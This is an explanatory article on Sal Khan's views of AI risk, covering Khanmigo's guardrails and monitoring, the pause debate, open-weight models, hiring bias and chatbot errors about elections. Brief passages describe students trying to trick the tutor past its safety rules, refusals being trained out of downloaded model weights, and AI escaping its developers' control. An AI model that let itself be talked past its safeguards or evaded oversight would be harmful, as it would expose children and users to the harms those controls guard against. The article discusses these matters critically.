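# Sal Khan's views on AI risk, misinformation and responsible deployment

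## Sal Khan, Khanmigo and what he means by guardrails

Salman "Sal" Khan (born 1976) is an American educator and the founder and chief executive of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons and practice exercises online. It grew out of the remote maths tutoring he gave a young cousin in 2004, when he was a hedge-fund analyst, and it now reaches more than 190 million people worldwide, according to College Board's *Sal Khan*. People listen to him on AI because of that reach and because he saw the technology early. In the summer of 2022, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI approached him, hoping Khan Academy could showcase the technology's benefits, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a reprint of an April 2026 interview by the education news site Chalkbeat. OpenAI gave his team early access to GPT-4, a stronger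 model than the one behind ChatGPT, which was released that November.

GPT-4 is a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which lets it continue a text or answer a question. It is a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Large language models also hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Khan saw GPT-4 invent facts and get sums wrong in 2022, and some of his staff wanted nothing to do with it. In Masters of Scale's *Meet your kid’s new AI tutor*, a 2024 interview, Khan recalled that he told staff to write the risks down and "turn them into features that mitigate the risks." That work led to Khanmigo, an AI tutor for students and an assistant for teachers, which Khan Academy launched in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

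Khan uses "guardrails" to mean the technical limits, monitoring and rules that keep an AI system to its intended use. He thinks the dangers of AI are real, but that people with good aims should still build useful systems, with guardrails in place. Khanmigo is his main example.

### The book and the statements since

Khan (2024) states the position most fully in *Brave New Words*, which Viking published that May. The title plays on *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a dystopia of contented, engineered citizens. Bob Safian, who interviewed Khan for Masters of Scale, thought the pun was meant to stress the word "brave". That reading fits the book's closing call for "educated bravery", by which Khan means knowing the risks and moving ahead regardless. Most of the book is about teaching, but two parts deal with risks, according to the contents list from the bookseller Hugendubel. Part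 V, "Keeping Kids Safe", has chapters on bias and misinformation, data collection, and transparency, and Part IX, "Work & What Comes Next", covers employment.

In later comments, Khan has shifted his emphasis on what an AI tutor can do and how much people should worry about jobs.

- 2023: In a TED talk, Khan predicts "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", in the words that Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* reproduces. He also argues against a pause in AI development, on the ground that bad actors would ignore it.
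- 2024: Around the book's release, Khan, in *What Khan Academy’s Founder Thinks About AI in Education*, describes AI as a technology that "amplifies human intent", neither good nor bad in itself.
- 11 March 2025: On stage in California, as Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025) records, he repeats the point about intent, admits that most students do not know how to use his tutor, and hopes that AI companies will prove more accountable than social media companies did.
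- August 2025: On the podcast that Chicago Booth Review's *Should Chatbots Teach Our Children?* (2025) introduces, he asks whether schools should use AI at all where pencil and paper would do.
- 27 December 2025: Khan (2025), in *A 1 Percent Solution to the Looming A.I. Job Apocalypse*, an essay for The New York Times, proposes that companies fund the retraining of displaced workers.
- February 2026: He tells Fortune (2026) that people "behind closed doors" talk of doing the same work with a quarter of the team.
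- April 2026: He tells Chalkbeat that for many students Khanmigo was "a non-event", and that he sees AI as "part of the solution".
- Later in 2026: Khan, in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, denies having said that AI tutoring failed, and argues against banning AI in schools.

In September 2026 he added that he did not regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it would work. His forecasts for the tutor have become much more modest over three years, but his view that well-meaning people should not wait has hardly changed.

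### How the guardrails work

Under-18s can get access to Khanmigo only through a school district, a parent's account, or an essay a teacher assigns in the writing tool. Khan Academy also requires participants to accept a warning that the AI can mislead them, get facts and sums wrong, and produce inappropriate material.

When a student is stuck on an algebra problem and asks for the answer, Khanmigo replies with a hint or a question. Khan Academy produces this behaviour by fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen material) and by prompt engineering (giving it standing instructions that narrow what it does). Matt Lucky, who reviewed the book for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, retells Khan's example of a student who makes a mistake with the distributive property. The tutor asks the student to write out the reasoning, then points to the step that needs another look. For essays,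 Khanmigo helps with the thesis and outline and gives feedback on drafts. The teacher can see how the student wrote the essay, including any large blocks of pasted text.

None of this guarantees that Khanmigo will always refuse. Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?* forbids students from tricking the tutor into ignoring its safety rules, a ban that would be unnecessary if the tutor always followed its instructions.

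Teachers, parents and, in some cases, school administrators can read the conversation, and Khan Academy tells the child that they can. Safian suggested to Khan that this might feel "a little creepy", since students confide in a chatbot more readily when it seems private. Khan called it "a very real tension" that his organisation was still debating. He said Khan Academy was "erring on the side of safety" for now and would be guided partly by what districts and parents were comfortable with.

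While the student and the tutor talk, a separate moderation system checks the text and any images. It combines language models with other software, and people review some of its work. According to Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?*, the system looks for profanity, threats (even joking ones), sexual content, bullying and references to self-harm. The rule of thumb for students is to write only what they could say aloud in a classroom with young children present. Khan Academy acknowledges that the system makes mistakes and, because it puts safety first, sometimes flags harmless messages.

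When a child's Khanmigo conversation is flagged, an adult gets an email and an on-screen notice. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, a parent who arranged the child's access gets the alert. In a school district, the alert goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, outside an assignment, to the student's main teachers. District parents with linked accounts aren't alerted, but they can find the flagged exchange in the chat history.

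When OpenAI's moderation tool gives a high-confidence score to something like a violent threat or a sign of self-harm, the alert can go to administrators as well as teachers. Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* states that this happens only if the district has manually added their names to a list, which is empty by default. Teachers get every alert in the same format, so one about suicide looks much like one about swearing. Once the software has detected and forwarded a message, protection depends on a busy adult opening an email.

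Khan Academy also caps how much a person can use the AI each day. Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* says this is because long sessions tend to produce repetitive answers or drift away from schoolwork, but it does not state the limit in messages or minutes. The cap seems to conflict with Khan Academy's *For parents*, a sales page that offers families "unlimited" support.

The daily cap, visible chats, moderation and email alert all date from 2023 and still apply in 2026, but the tutoring has changed. Khanmigo used to sit in a separate tab, where students had to ask it for help. Now it is part of the exercises. It offers little more than a hint and some encouragement before a student has tried a problem, then appears by itself after a wrong answer. Schools can switch it off altogether. Khan Academy says in its policy on responsible AI that it cannot yet eliminate all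 the risks.

### What happened in classrooms

Access to Khanmigo grew quickly, but only a minority of students engaged with it. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Launches Khanmigo Writing Coach* (2024) reported that the 2023–24 pilot had 65,000 students and teachers in 53 districts, and by March 2025 the number had passed 450,000. In 2024 Khan estimated that about 20 percent of students took to the tutor immediately. In March 2025 he said that 80 to 85 percent did not know how to ask it questions or engage with it. In spring 2026 Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reported that only around 15 percent of students with access engaged, although Khanmigo had recorded 108 million interactions since launch. These are the organisation's own numbers, and it does not define "engage", but they are unflattering enough that there is little reason to suspect them. Khan at first blamed schooling, which in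 his view leaves many students unused to asking questions. By April 2026 he was comparing Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to come over, and said that "Some will; most won't."

The best outside evidence is *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial maths sessions gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, compared with students doing the usual remedial work. (In his TED talk, Khan had cited a 1984 study in which human tutoring raised results by two standard deviations.) Earlier studies had found about the same gain for Khan Academy without AI, which suggests that the tutor added little, though the trial had no group using Khan Academy alone. While 96 percent of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the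 median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that many students tried to get the answer out of it and largely gave up on it when it refused. The guardrail against cheating therefore seems to have worked, but also to have driven many students away. This is a problem for Khan's larger argument, because those students can turn to a chatbot without such guardrails. A teacher at an Indiana school that adopted Khanmigo early told Chalkbeat that more of her students use AI just to find answers than to learn. Khan told Barshay he was confident that the early release did "no harm", citing his team's precautions over data, safety, cheating and hallucination. Those precautions are a reason to expect little harm, but a trial designed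 around maths scores cannot show how many dangerous messages the moderation missed. The trial also tested the 2023 version of Khanmigo, and there has not yet been a comparable trial of the redesign.

### His interest in the matter, and the reviewers' complaint

Khan has a stake in the answer. His organisation built its AI product on OpenAI's models, charges families $4 a month for it and offers it to school districts. It has since added other partners, which makes Khan less dependent on OpenAI but not on the AI industry. Microsoft joined in May 2024. In January 2026, Gomes (2026) announced in *Collaborating with Khan Academy to build the best AI tools for learners* that Google's Gemini models would power Khan Academy's Writing Coach and also serve Schoolhouse.world, a tutoring nonprofit that Khan co-founded. Khan Academy has also used Google's engineers and models to develop Khanmigo itself,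 according to its *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*.

Khan Academy is a nonprofit with no shareholders to enrich, and Khan publicly praised the Tennessee trial, which someone focused on sales might not have mentioned. Still, his principles tend to favor using his product. In his 2026 reply to critics, he calls school bans on AI "a velvet rope disguised as caution tape", arguing that richer families would still find tutors at home. The same page ends by inviting school districts to request a demo.

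Jon Cardoso-Silva, writing for the London School of Economics in 2024, liked Khan's vision but found that Khan's book presents Khanmigo as the future of education and says too little about general AI tools not designed for learning. He thinks Khan's plan works only if a school puts everyone on one platform or makes sure that every tool has equivalent safeguards. That condition is hard to meet because students already have AI in their phones, search engines and word processors, and the Tennessee results make it look even harder.

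Lucky writes that the book reads in part like a design history, in which Khan takes up familiar worries one by one and describes the Khanmigo feature for each. That fairly describes what Khan told his staff to do in 2022. The approach suits worries that a designer can fix, but Lucky worries that legislators in a recession might cut teachers and let AI "pick up the slack", and that the laptop that carries Khanmigo also carries every app competing for a child's attention. Khan's answer on teachers, which he repeated on the August 2025 podcast, is that he expects AI to support them, not replace them. Neither review includes a reply from him to the complaint that the book revolves around his own product. He has since moved somewhat closer to Lucky's view on the limits of design, telling Chalkbeat that "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems."

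## His case against a pause, and his views on misuse and regulation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. Khan gave his TED talk the next month. Most of it is a demonstration of Khanmigo, and he gets to the pause only in the closing minutes. Khan, in *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, argues in four steps:

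1. If people "act with fear" and call a halt, those who follow rules will pause or slow down.
2. Those who break rules, among them totalitarian governments and criminal organisations, will speed up.
3. The result is a world in which "the good actors have worse AIs than the bad actors", and Khan thinks this is the real dystopia.
4. Calling for a pause is therefore "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy", because it helps to bring about the future that its supporters fear.

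He credited the remark about rule breakers to Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, who had spoken about AI and war at the same conference.

Khan made the case again that May in a television interview, PBS's *Personalized AI Tutors?* (2023), but this time he said only that criminals and authoritarian states would not slow down. This is more plausible than saying they would speed up, since a pause in California gives a criminal gang no obvious reason to work faster. But if they only keep their current pace, the outcome depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind they are when it starts, and Khan estimates neither. He also treats governments and gangs alike, although a pause would affect them differently. A large state can pay for its own laboratories, while a gang mostly uses models that someone else has trained and would also be stuck with the existing ones if the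 leading companies stopped.

Khan also told the TED audience that people who expect AI to work out because the Industrial Revolution did should not "relax and just hope for the best". He thinks the outcome depends on what people do. He wants them to build guardrails, introduce "reasonable regulations" when problems arise, and "fight like hell for the positive use cases", above all those that improve human intelligence.

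### What good uses are supposed to do about bad ones

Fighting for positive uses of AI does not obviously help against misuse, since a maths tutor does nothing to stop a scammer from cloning somebody's voice. Khan answers in his TED talk that capable AI should stay in responsible hands. That is a reason for OpenAI to keep developing AI, but a much weaker reason for Khan Academy to build a tutor, because a good tutor doesn't give the police better AI than the gangs have.

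Khan gave a version of his argument that fits his own organisation better in a podcast with the educational video maker Hank Green, The Verge's *Sal Khan is hopeful that AI won't destroy education* (2025). He recalled thinking in 2022 that if Khan Academy held back, other people would build AI for schools anyway, and "they're not going to care" whether it helped students cheat. This version, in which the rivals are careless education companies rather than dictators, is more plausible. It is also more modest, since the benefit is that a school that wants an AI tutor gets at least one option with monitoring built in.

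Good uses of AI might also supply defences against misuse. Khan doesn't say this in the TED talk, but he has described classroom defences elsewhere. On a Chicago Booth Review podcast in August 2025, he mentioned Khanmigo's check for pasted text in essays. In PBS News' *Can AI tools transform education for the better?* (2026), he argued that children who use AI at school under guidance will be better prepared when they meet a deepfake online. This may well help people who see a deepfake, but it does much less for the person depicted. A girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake.

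Khanmigo also has value as a working example. In the introduction to his book, Khan writes that OpenAI wanted Khan Academy as a showcase partly because it thought GPT-4 might unnerve people as well as excite them. He told Green something similar, that the technology would frighten people and they would need somebody they could trust. Khanmigo shows that a company can offer children a monitored chatbot. This makes it harder for other companies to claim that guardrails are impractical, although it gives them no reason to add any unless customers demand them or the law requires them.

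When Khan talks about AI as a whole, he tends to weigh its benefits against its harms. He told PBS that organisations like his should reduce the risks and increase the benefits, so that AI "net, net becomes a massive positive for humanity". The benefits could outweigh the harms even if no fraud were prevented.

Khan also makes a more modest argument in the book's introduction. He writes that it was not up to him or Khan Academy to decide whether the technology went ahead, because it "was already moving forward", so he asked what good they could do with it. The first chapter is called "Throwing Away the Bottle", and *Khan's Brave New Words* (2024), a reader's summary, summarises the chapter's message as the genie being out of the bottle. Someone could accept all of this and build an AI tutor while still campaigning for a pause.

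### Enforced bans, late rules and loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked since 2001 on how to keep advanced AI from killing everyone, spoke at the same TED conference and proposed far stricter measures than those in the open letter. He wanted an international coalition to ban large training runs, track all sales of the chips used for them and monitor every data centre. The coalition would have to be willing to risk armed conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country outside the agreement.

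Khan's argument barely addresses this proposal, which would require rule breakers to stop too. They would struggle to hide, because training a leading model takes a great many chips and a great deal of electricity. Khan could reply that no such coalition will ever form, and Yudkowsky himself did not expect one. But to defend that reply, Khan would have to discuss whether rival governments could agree on a ban and check that the others were keeping to it, and he doesn't. Laws against fraud also depend on enforcement, because only honest people obey them willingly, and nobody concludes that we should do without them.

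Khan's argument is much stronger against a pause that binds only American companies, whether by promise or by law. The open letter would have produced roughly that kind of pause if other governments had refused to join. No major laboratory paused, so his prediction was never tested.

His timing for regulation is a separate problem. On PBS he described the cautious camp as wanting to "regulate it before we actually see it cause problems", and rejected that along with the slowdown. Waiting has some merit. In 2022 his staff worried about cheating and hallucination, but the most common problem with Khanmigo turned out to be that students ignored it, which no rule written that year would have dealt with. Waiting also does little damage when people can undo the harm, as with a wrong hint in algebra or a false alarm from the moderation system. It does far more when the harm is a deepfake that has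 already spread round a school, or a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody can recall either. Yudkowsky's fear, that AI will kill everyone, is the extreme case.

Yudkowsky was also talking about a different danger, that an AI system could escape its developers' control, while Khan's argument concerns people misusing AI. If a system escapes control, it hardly matters whether its developers were good, and hurrying to keep them ahead of bad actors leaves them less time to make the system safe. Walter Isaacson gave Khan a chance to address this danger in a PBS interview, when he mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had spoken of a possible existential threat and asked what Khan thought. Khan said that nobody could predict exactly what would happen, then turned to his argument about criminals and authoritarian states.

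He gets a little closer in the book's introduction, where he notes that science fiction writers have seen general-purpose AI as the kind that could lead to "both utopian and dystopian futures". But his own dark scenarios there are lost jobs, students who never learn to write, data collection on children, addiction, and bad actors who "defraud or brainwash" people. He does not mention a system that acts against everyone's wishes, nor does he discuss that risk in the TED talk or in his long interviews with The Verge and PBS News. He may think the risk is remote, but he hasn't argued that it is, so he hasn't answered Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting a ban.

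### Does technology only amplify intent?

Khan's favourite principle about misuse is that technology amplifies people's intent. He has applied it mostly to students. On a Knowledge at Wharton podcast, the marketing professor Kartik Hosanagar raised research by a colleague, Hamsa Bastani, which found that AI improved students' performance but made it harder for them to acquire skills. Khan answered that relying too much on AI is no different from relying too much on a person who does the work for you. He said the intent "could be positive intent, or it could be lazy intent", and that schools need oversight and guardrails to deal with the lazy kind.

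In Kay's (2025) BBC interview, *The best-case scenario for AI in schools*, Khan gave a similar answer, using an example from his own work. To write a graduation speech, he dictated his thoughts, had an AI transcribe them, and then asked for other ways to phrase each paragraph. He said that he threw away 99 percent of the suggestions. He told Kay that people who want to cut corners will use AI to do so, but that they usually weren't the best performers before and won't be afterwards.

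This is true but incomplete. The same model can coach one student and write another's essay, but harm also depends on the product, as Khan's own remarks show. He told PBS News in April 2026 that most students who get a traditional assignment and have access to ChatGPT will take the shortcut. He also said that Khan Academy had complained to some AI providers that the assistants built into web browsers were undermining children's work on its site. If fewer students take the shortcut when it isn't on the screen, then much of the harm depends on the companies that put it there.

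The principle is also weak on serious misuse, because amplifying everyone's intentions does not keep good and bad in balance. One swindler with a voice-cloning program can call thousands of pensioners, and the many people using AI to improve their speeches do nothing to protect those pensioners.

### Open-weight models

In a 2024 Big Think interview, *Khan Academy’s founder on how AI can supercharge “mastery learning”*, Khan was unusually definite about how to limit misuse. He said of OpenAI, "I actually don't want them to open-source the model," though many people think the company should treat its software as a common good. He was talking about what specialists call an open-weight release, in which a company publishes the numbers that a model learned in training so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

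His reason was that people with nothing to lose could then remove the guardrails. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and answers and close abusers' accounts. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads the weights has no filter to get past and no account to lose, and can train away the refusals with a fairly small set of examples. Khanmigo's monitoring and alerts would also disappear, because they are separate from the model.

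Khan gave two examples. One was a neo-Nazi group retraining the model on fascist literature. The other, which was already happening, was children making deepfakes of classmates "doing horrible or illegal things". He said they used open-source models because OpenAI wouldn't let them do it with ChatGPT.

The neo-Nazi example follows directly from how open weights work. The deepfakes are a poor reason for keeping ChatGPT's language model closed, because making them requires an image generator, and people could already download capable ones in 2024.

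His advice to OpenAI also seems to conflict with his case against a pause. In 2023 he said that when responsible people hold back, irresponsible people get ahead, but a year later he asked a company he trusted to hold back. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to preserve a lead, with OpenAI continuing to build but keeping the results to itself. That plan works only if other developers keep their models closed too.

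OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, while keeping its strongest models closed. Before the release, it tested for the kind of misuse Khan worried about by retraining the larger model for dangerous work in biology and hacking, and judged that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones. A neo-Nazi group can therefore now get a capable model to retrain, regardless of what OpenAI releases.

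Hosted models have not always been safe either. Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and in some cases of children. Grok ran on xAI's servers, so the company could have blocked the requests from the start. Khan's claim that the trouble comes from open models therefore holds only when the host is willing to refuse such requests. The episode also partly supports him, because xAI restricted the feature after an international outcry, which it could not have done with copies on other people's computers.

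The main argument for open weights is that if a handful of companies hold all the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what. With open weights, outside researchers can examine a model closely, and a school could run a tutor on its own machines without sending children's conversations to anyone. Supporters can also borrow Khan's TED argument. If the danger is that good actors have worse AI than bad ones, then good actors without much money need good models too. In the Big Think interview, Khan replied that building these models costs more than even the biggest nonprofits can raise, so somebody has to attract investors. That explains why OpenAI would want to sell access, but it doesn't show that the public is safer when only a few companies control the technology.

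### Deepfakes and Jay Gatsby

Khan is enthusiastic about other kinds of imitation. His usual example is Saanvi, a ninth-grader in India at Khan World School, an online school he helped found. She couldn't work out why Jay Gatsby keeps staring at a green light in *The Great Gatsby*, so she asked Khanmigo to play Gatsby and put the question to him. By Khan's account, they talked for about an hour and she apologised at the end for taking up his time. Students can also debate federalism with a simulated James Madison.

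Big Think draws the line between living people, whose careers and reputations a deepfake can ruin, and characters who are fictional or long dead. Khan's own practice is a little looser. One of the first things he asked GPT-4 to do in 2022 was rewrite the Declaration of Independence in the voice of Donald Trump, and he prints the result in his book. The Gatsby simulation and the Trump parody differ from a deepfake of a classmate because everyone knows they aren't real and nobody gets hurt. Khan himself stresses that Saanvi knew she was talking to a simulation.

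Madison is a harder case than Gatsby because he was a real person with real opinions. A student who knows that the Madison on the screen is a simulation may still believe that the real Madison said the same things. Khan expects virtual-reality lessons to become common within about ten years, and a convincing face and voice will make that mistake easier.

### Which rules he would support

In March 2025 Khan said he hoped AI companies would prove more accountable than social media companies. His hope rests largely on his opinion of the people who run the AI companies. On the Chicago Booth podcast he said that most people in the field want to believe they are doing good for humanity, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had approached him for that reason and not only to look good. Grok fits this hope poorly, because Musk controls both the chatbot and the social network where the images spread.

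Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts that podcast, asked Khan what would stop Khan Academy from turning into a business and exploiting its data on how millions of children learn. Khan said that he had made it a nonprofit partly for this reason, that it would never sell the data, and that it does not let outside AI companies use it. After the interview, Zingales said that he trusted Khan "100 percent" but still wanted the law to step in, because Khan won't be there forever and OpenAI also started as a nonprofit. This is a good objection to Khan's wider position too. He relies on well-meaning people to build AI with guardrails, and says little about what should happen when they leave, change their minds or need the money.

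Khan had several chances in 2025 and 2026 to say which regulations he considers reasonable. Zingales's co-host, Bethany McLean, asked him for one condition that schools should meet before they bring in AI. He said he could list several on transparency and security, but preferred to offer "guidance", which was to know what problem you are trying to solve. When Green asked him about companies training AI on educational videos like theirs, Khan leaned towards seeing it as learning, not theft, and left the question to the courts. In his December 2025 essay on jobs, he treats taxes and bans on automation as a backlash that companies should try to avoid.

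He is much more specific about classrooms. On PBS News he suggested that children might use AI for perhaps 20 minutes once a week, with a teacher asking them whether they can believe its answers. He also said that anything a student must be able to do alone should be done in class under supervision, because software cannot reliably detect AI cheating. In 2023 he told PBS that a college might use AI in admissions if applicants know how it works and the college tests it for bias. He offers these sensible conditions as advice to schools and colleges. He also calls for regulation, but in these interviews he does not name a law, a licence or a regulator that he would support.

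Rana el Kaliouby, whose former company developed software to read facial expressions, interviewed Khan for a Masters of Scale podcast and asked whether an AI tutor might one day watch students through a camera to see how they feel. Khan said it could "go very creepy very fast", but expected it to happen within about five years. In general, he thought people shouldn't run away from something that helps children learn just because it raises tough issues, though they would have to be very careful about who holds the data. Since February 2025, however, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Khan did not say whether he thought the EU should have waited for problems to arise.

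## Why he judges AI misinformation and bias against existing human failings

In the chapter of *Brave New Words* on bias and misinformation, Khan notes that EU regulators class AI that evaluates job applicants or students as high-risk because it may bring bias into sensitive decisions. He agrees that it may, but objects that people compare AI with a perfect judge when they should compare it with the people and institutions that do the job now. He applies this standard throughout the chapter.

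Khan writes that for at least ten years before ChatGPT, social media companies used specialised AI to keep people on their sites and show them more advertisements, often by promoting material that upset them or reinforced what they already believed. Search results once put credible sites first, but now NASA and the Mayo Clinic struggle to compete with advertisers and with companies that pay to game the rankings. He also points to older failings. Newspapers and television learned long ago that fear sells, and governments used bad evidence to justify escalation in Vietnam after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, and later the invasion of Iraq, while respected institutions went along.

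Most of this is fair, but the social media example is awkward for Khan because it is a case of AI doing harm. Social media companies wanted to sell advertising, and by his own account this would have led to polarisation even if hostile governments hadn't exploited it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so chatbot companies now face some of the same pressure.

Khan says he isn't excusing AI's failings. When a model gets facts wrong, he asks whether it is "better or worse than what is already out there", and whether people with bad intentions can manipulate it more easily. Researchers can at least try to answer those questions.

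### Auditing a hiring tool

Khan's best example is hiring. Recruiters rely on keywords, universities and past employers, he writes, and interviews can be even worse because managers in the same organisation apply different standards. Few recruiters would let anyone measure their bias, but a company can test an AI on thousands or even millions of applications and keep adjusting it until it treats different groups alike within reasonable bounds.

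For example, suppose a company makes two copies of each of 1,000 applications, identical except that one is from Todd Miller and the other from Jamal Washington. The AI shortlists 300 of Todd's applications (30 percent) and 240 of Jamal's (24 percent). It picks both copies in 230 pairs, only Todd's in 70 and only Jamal's in 10. The company also runs some applications twice under the same name to check how often the AI changes its answer by chance. If chance can't explain the gap, the difference in names must be the cause.

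Suppose the company's recruiters take the same test and shortlist 320 Todds and 220 Jamals. Their gap is ten percentage points, compared with six for the AI. By Khan's standard the AI is the better choice, although it still shortlists 60 fewer Jamals than Todds.

The company would not learn whether either method finds good employees. It could also miss an AI that marks down graduates of historically black universities, because both copies list the same degree. To find that bias, someone has to think of it and run another test with the degree changed.

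Khan goes too far when he writes that we generally have no data on the bias of human evaluators. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to real employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Other economists have since used the method to compare individual large companies, but it takes thousands of fake applications and reveals little about any one recruiter. Software is easier to test because an employer can change the name on a single rejected application and run it again, whereas a recruiter can't be made to forget the first version.

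AI does have an advantage here, as long as someone audits it. Khan tends to compare an AI that a careful company has tested and corrected with a recruiter nobody has tested, but many employers will buy the software and use it without testing it.

Boulhrir (2025), in *Book Review*, complains that Khan assumes fair algorithms and better data can eliminate bias, and that he underestimates the social and political side of the problem. This is a little unfair, since Khan writes that perfect freedom from bias may be impossible even to define. But he also expects a well-tested AI to get much closer to judging applications on "actual merit", and people disagree about what counts as merit. If a company's past managers undervalued people who had taken time off to raise children, an AI trained on their decisions may undervalue all such applicants, regardless of their names.

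According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone has lost a job unfairly. An audit can show that an AI treats two groups alike on average without showing why it rejected a particular woman.

High-risk AI systems are allowed, but they must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The label covers software that sorts CVs as well as AI that scores exams. These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, and the rules for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026).

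### What happens when a person checks the AI

Khan doesn't want AI to choose employees by itself. He thinks it will work best as a check alongside people, reducing their bias and finding good candidates they might have missed. This seems sensible as long as people notice when the AI is biased.

To test whether they do, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 Americans to screen applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so a participant who was paying attention had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI.

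Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they received no recommendations or even-handed ones, but they mostly followed biased ones. For the better-paid jobs, they favoured white candidates 75 percent of the time when the simulated AI did so about 74 percent of the time, a level based on tests of real models. When the AI recommended only one group, participants favoured that group about 90 percent of the time. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Even some participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted towards them.

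The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional recruiters might be more careful. But the result weakens the case for the arrangement Khan recommends, and for any regulation that relies on a human reviewer to fix a biased tool. The researchers' Brookings article, *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. An employer could have recruiters choose first and see the AI's list only afterwards, which would be closer to the "extra check" Khan describes, but the experiment did not test this.

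It also shows how much judging AI against humans depends on which humans are chosen. A mildly biased AI might look better than the employers of 2004, but it looks worse than the volunteers of 2025, who treated the groups about equally until an AI advised them.

### Factual errors

In the book, Khan compares hallucination to a person misremembering something, with no intent to deceive. He says that models hallucinate less with each generation, and that GPT-4 is far better than GPT-3 in this respect. He also says that models can increasingly check their own facts by searching the internet, judging which sites are credible and correcting their answers.

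He was even more relaxed in his 2024 interview with Big Think. He had spent about an hour trying and failing to make ChatGPT hallucinate for a course he was preparing, and he called hallucination "a relatively low risk". He added that if he recited 100 facts from memory, he would almost certainly get some wrong too. He thought an AI was easier to audit than a person because one could search its code for errors and fix them. But no line of a language model's code contains a false date for someone to correct, so auditors have to ask the model many questions and check its answers, much as Khan's book proposes for hiring.

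The comparison with memory is fair as far as intent goes. But a chatbot often doesn't sound unsure the way a friend usually does when they can't quite remember a date. Garlikov (2026) describes in *Review of Brave new words* how he asked a chatbot whether a standard logical argument was valid. It wrongly said yes and gave an elaborate explanation that was entirely wrong, although lists of the valid forms are easy to find.

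Election questions are a harder test than an hour of Khan's questions, because voting rules differ between states and change often. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on seven AI services that researchers tested before the November 2026 midterms. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. More seriously, 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied widely between services, with ChatGPT wrong or outdated in one in ten answers to voting questions and Claude in one in three.

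Other testers got different rates because they asked different questions and counted errors differently. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the think tank ISD judged that 12 percent of answers to its general questions in English could seriously mislead a voter. Two of those answers gave the wrong date for Election Day. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported factual errors in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections.

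These figures don't settle the matter by Khan's standard, because the testers did not ask people the same questions. A voter's neighbour might easily do worse than 13.9 percent. A county election office, which voters can phone, ought to do much better. Chatbots could narrow the difference by referring people to that office, but the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that they pointed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time, even though their answers had improved.

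The evidence for the claim that errors fall with each generation is mixed. GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3, and chatbots in 2026 can answer many questions that neither could. But when prompted about false claims in the news, the leading chatbots repeated falsehoods 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. These figures come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and are cited in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard attributed the rise to chatbots having begun to search the web and stopped declining to answer.

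That is a problem for Khan's third claim, for a reason he gave himself a few pages earlier. If advertising and ranking tricks have spoiled search results, an AI that checks its facts by searching will find the same results. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. One guide included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Errors often came from websites the chatbots cited, which other people had apparently made with AI.

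### The flat earth and other false beliefs

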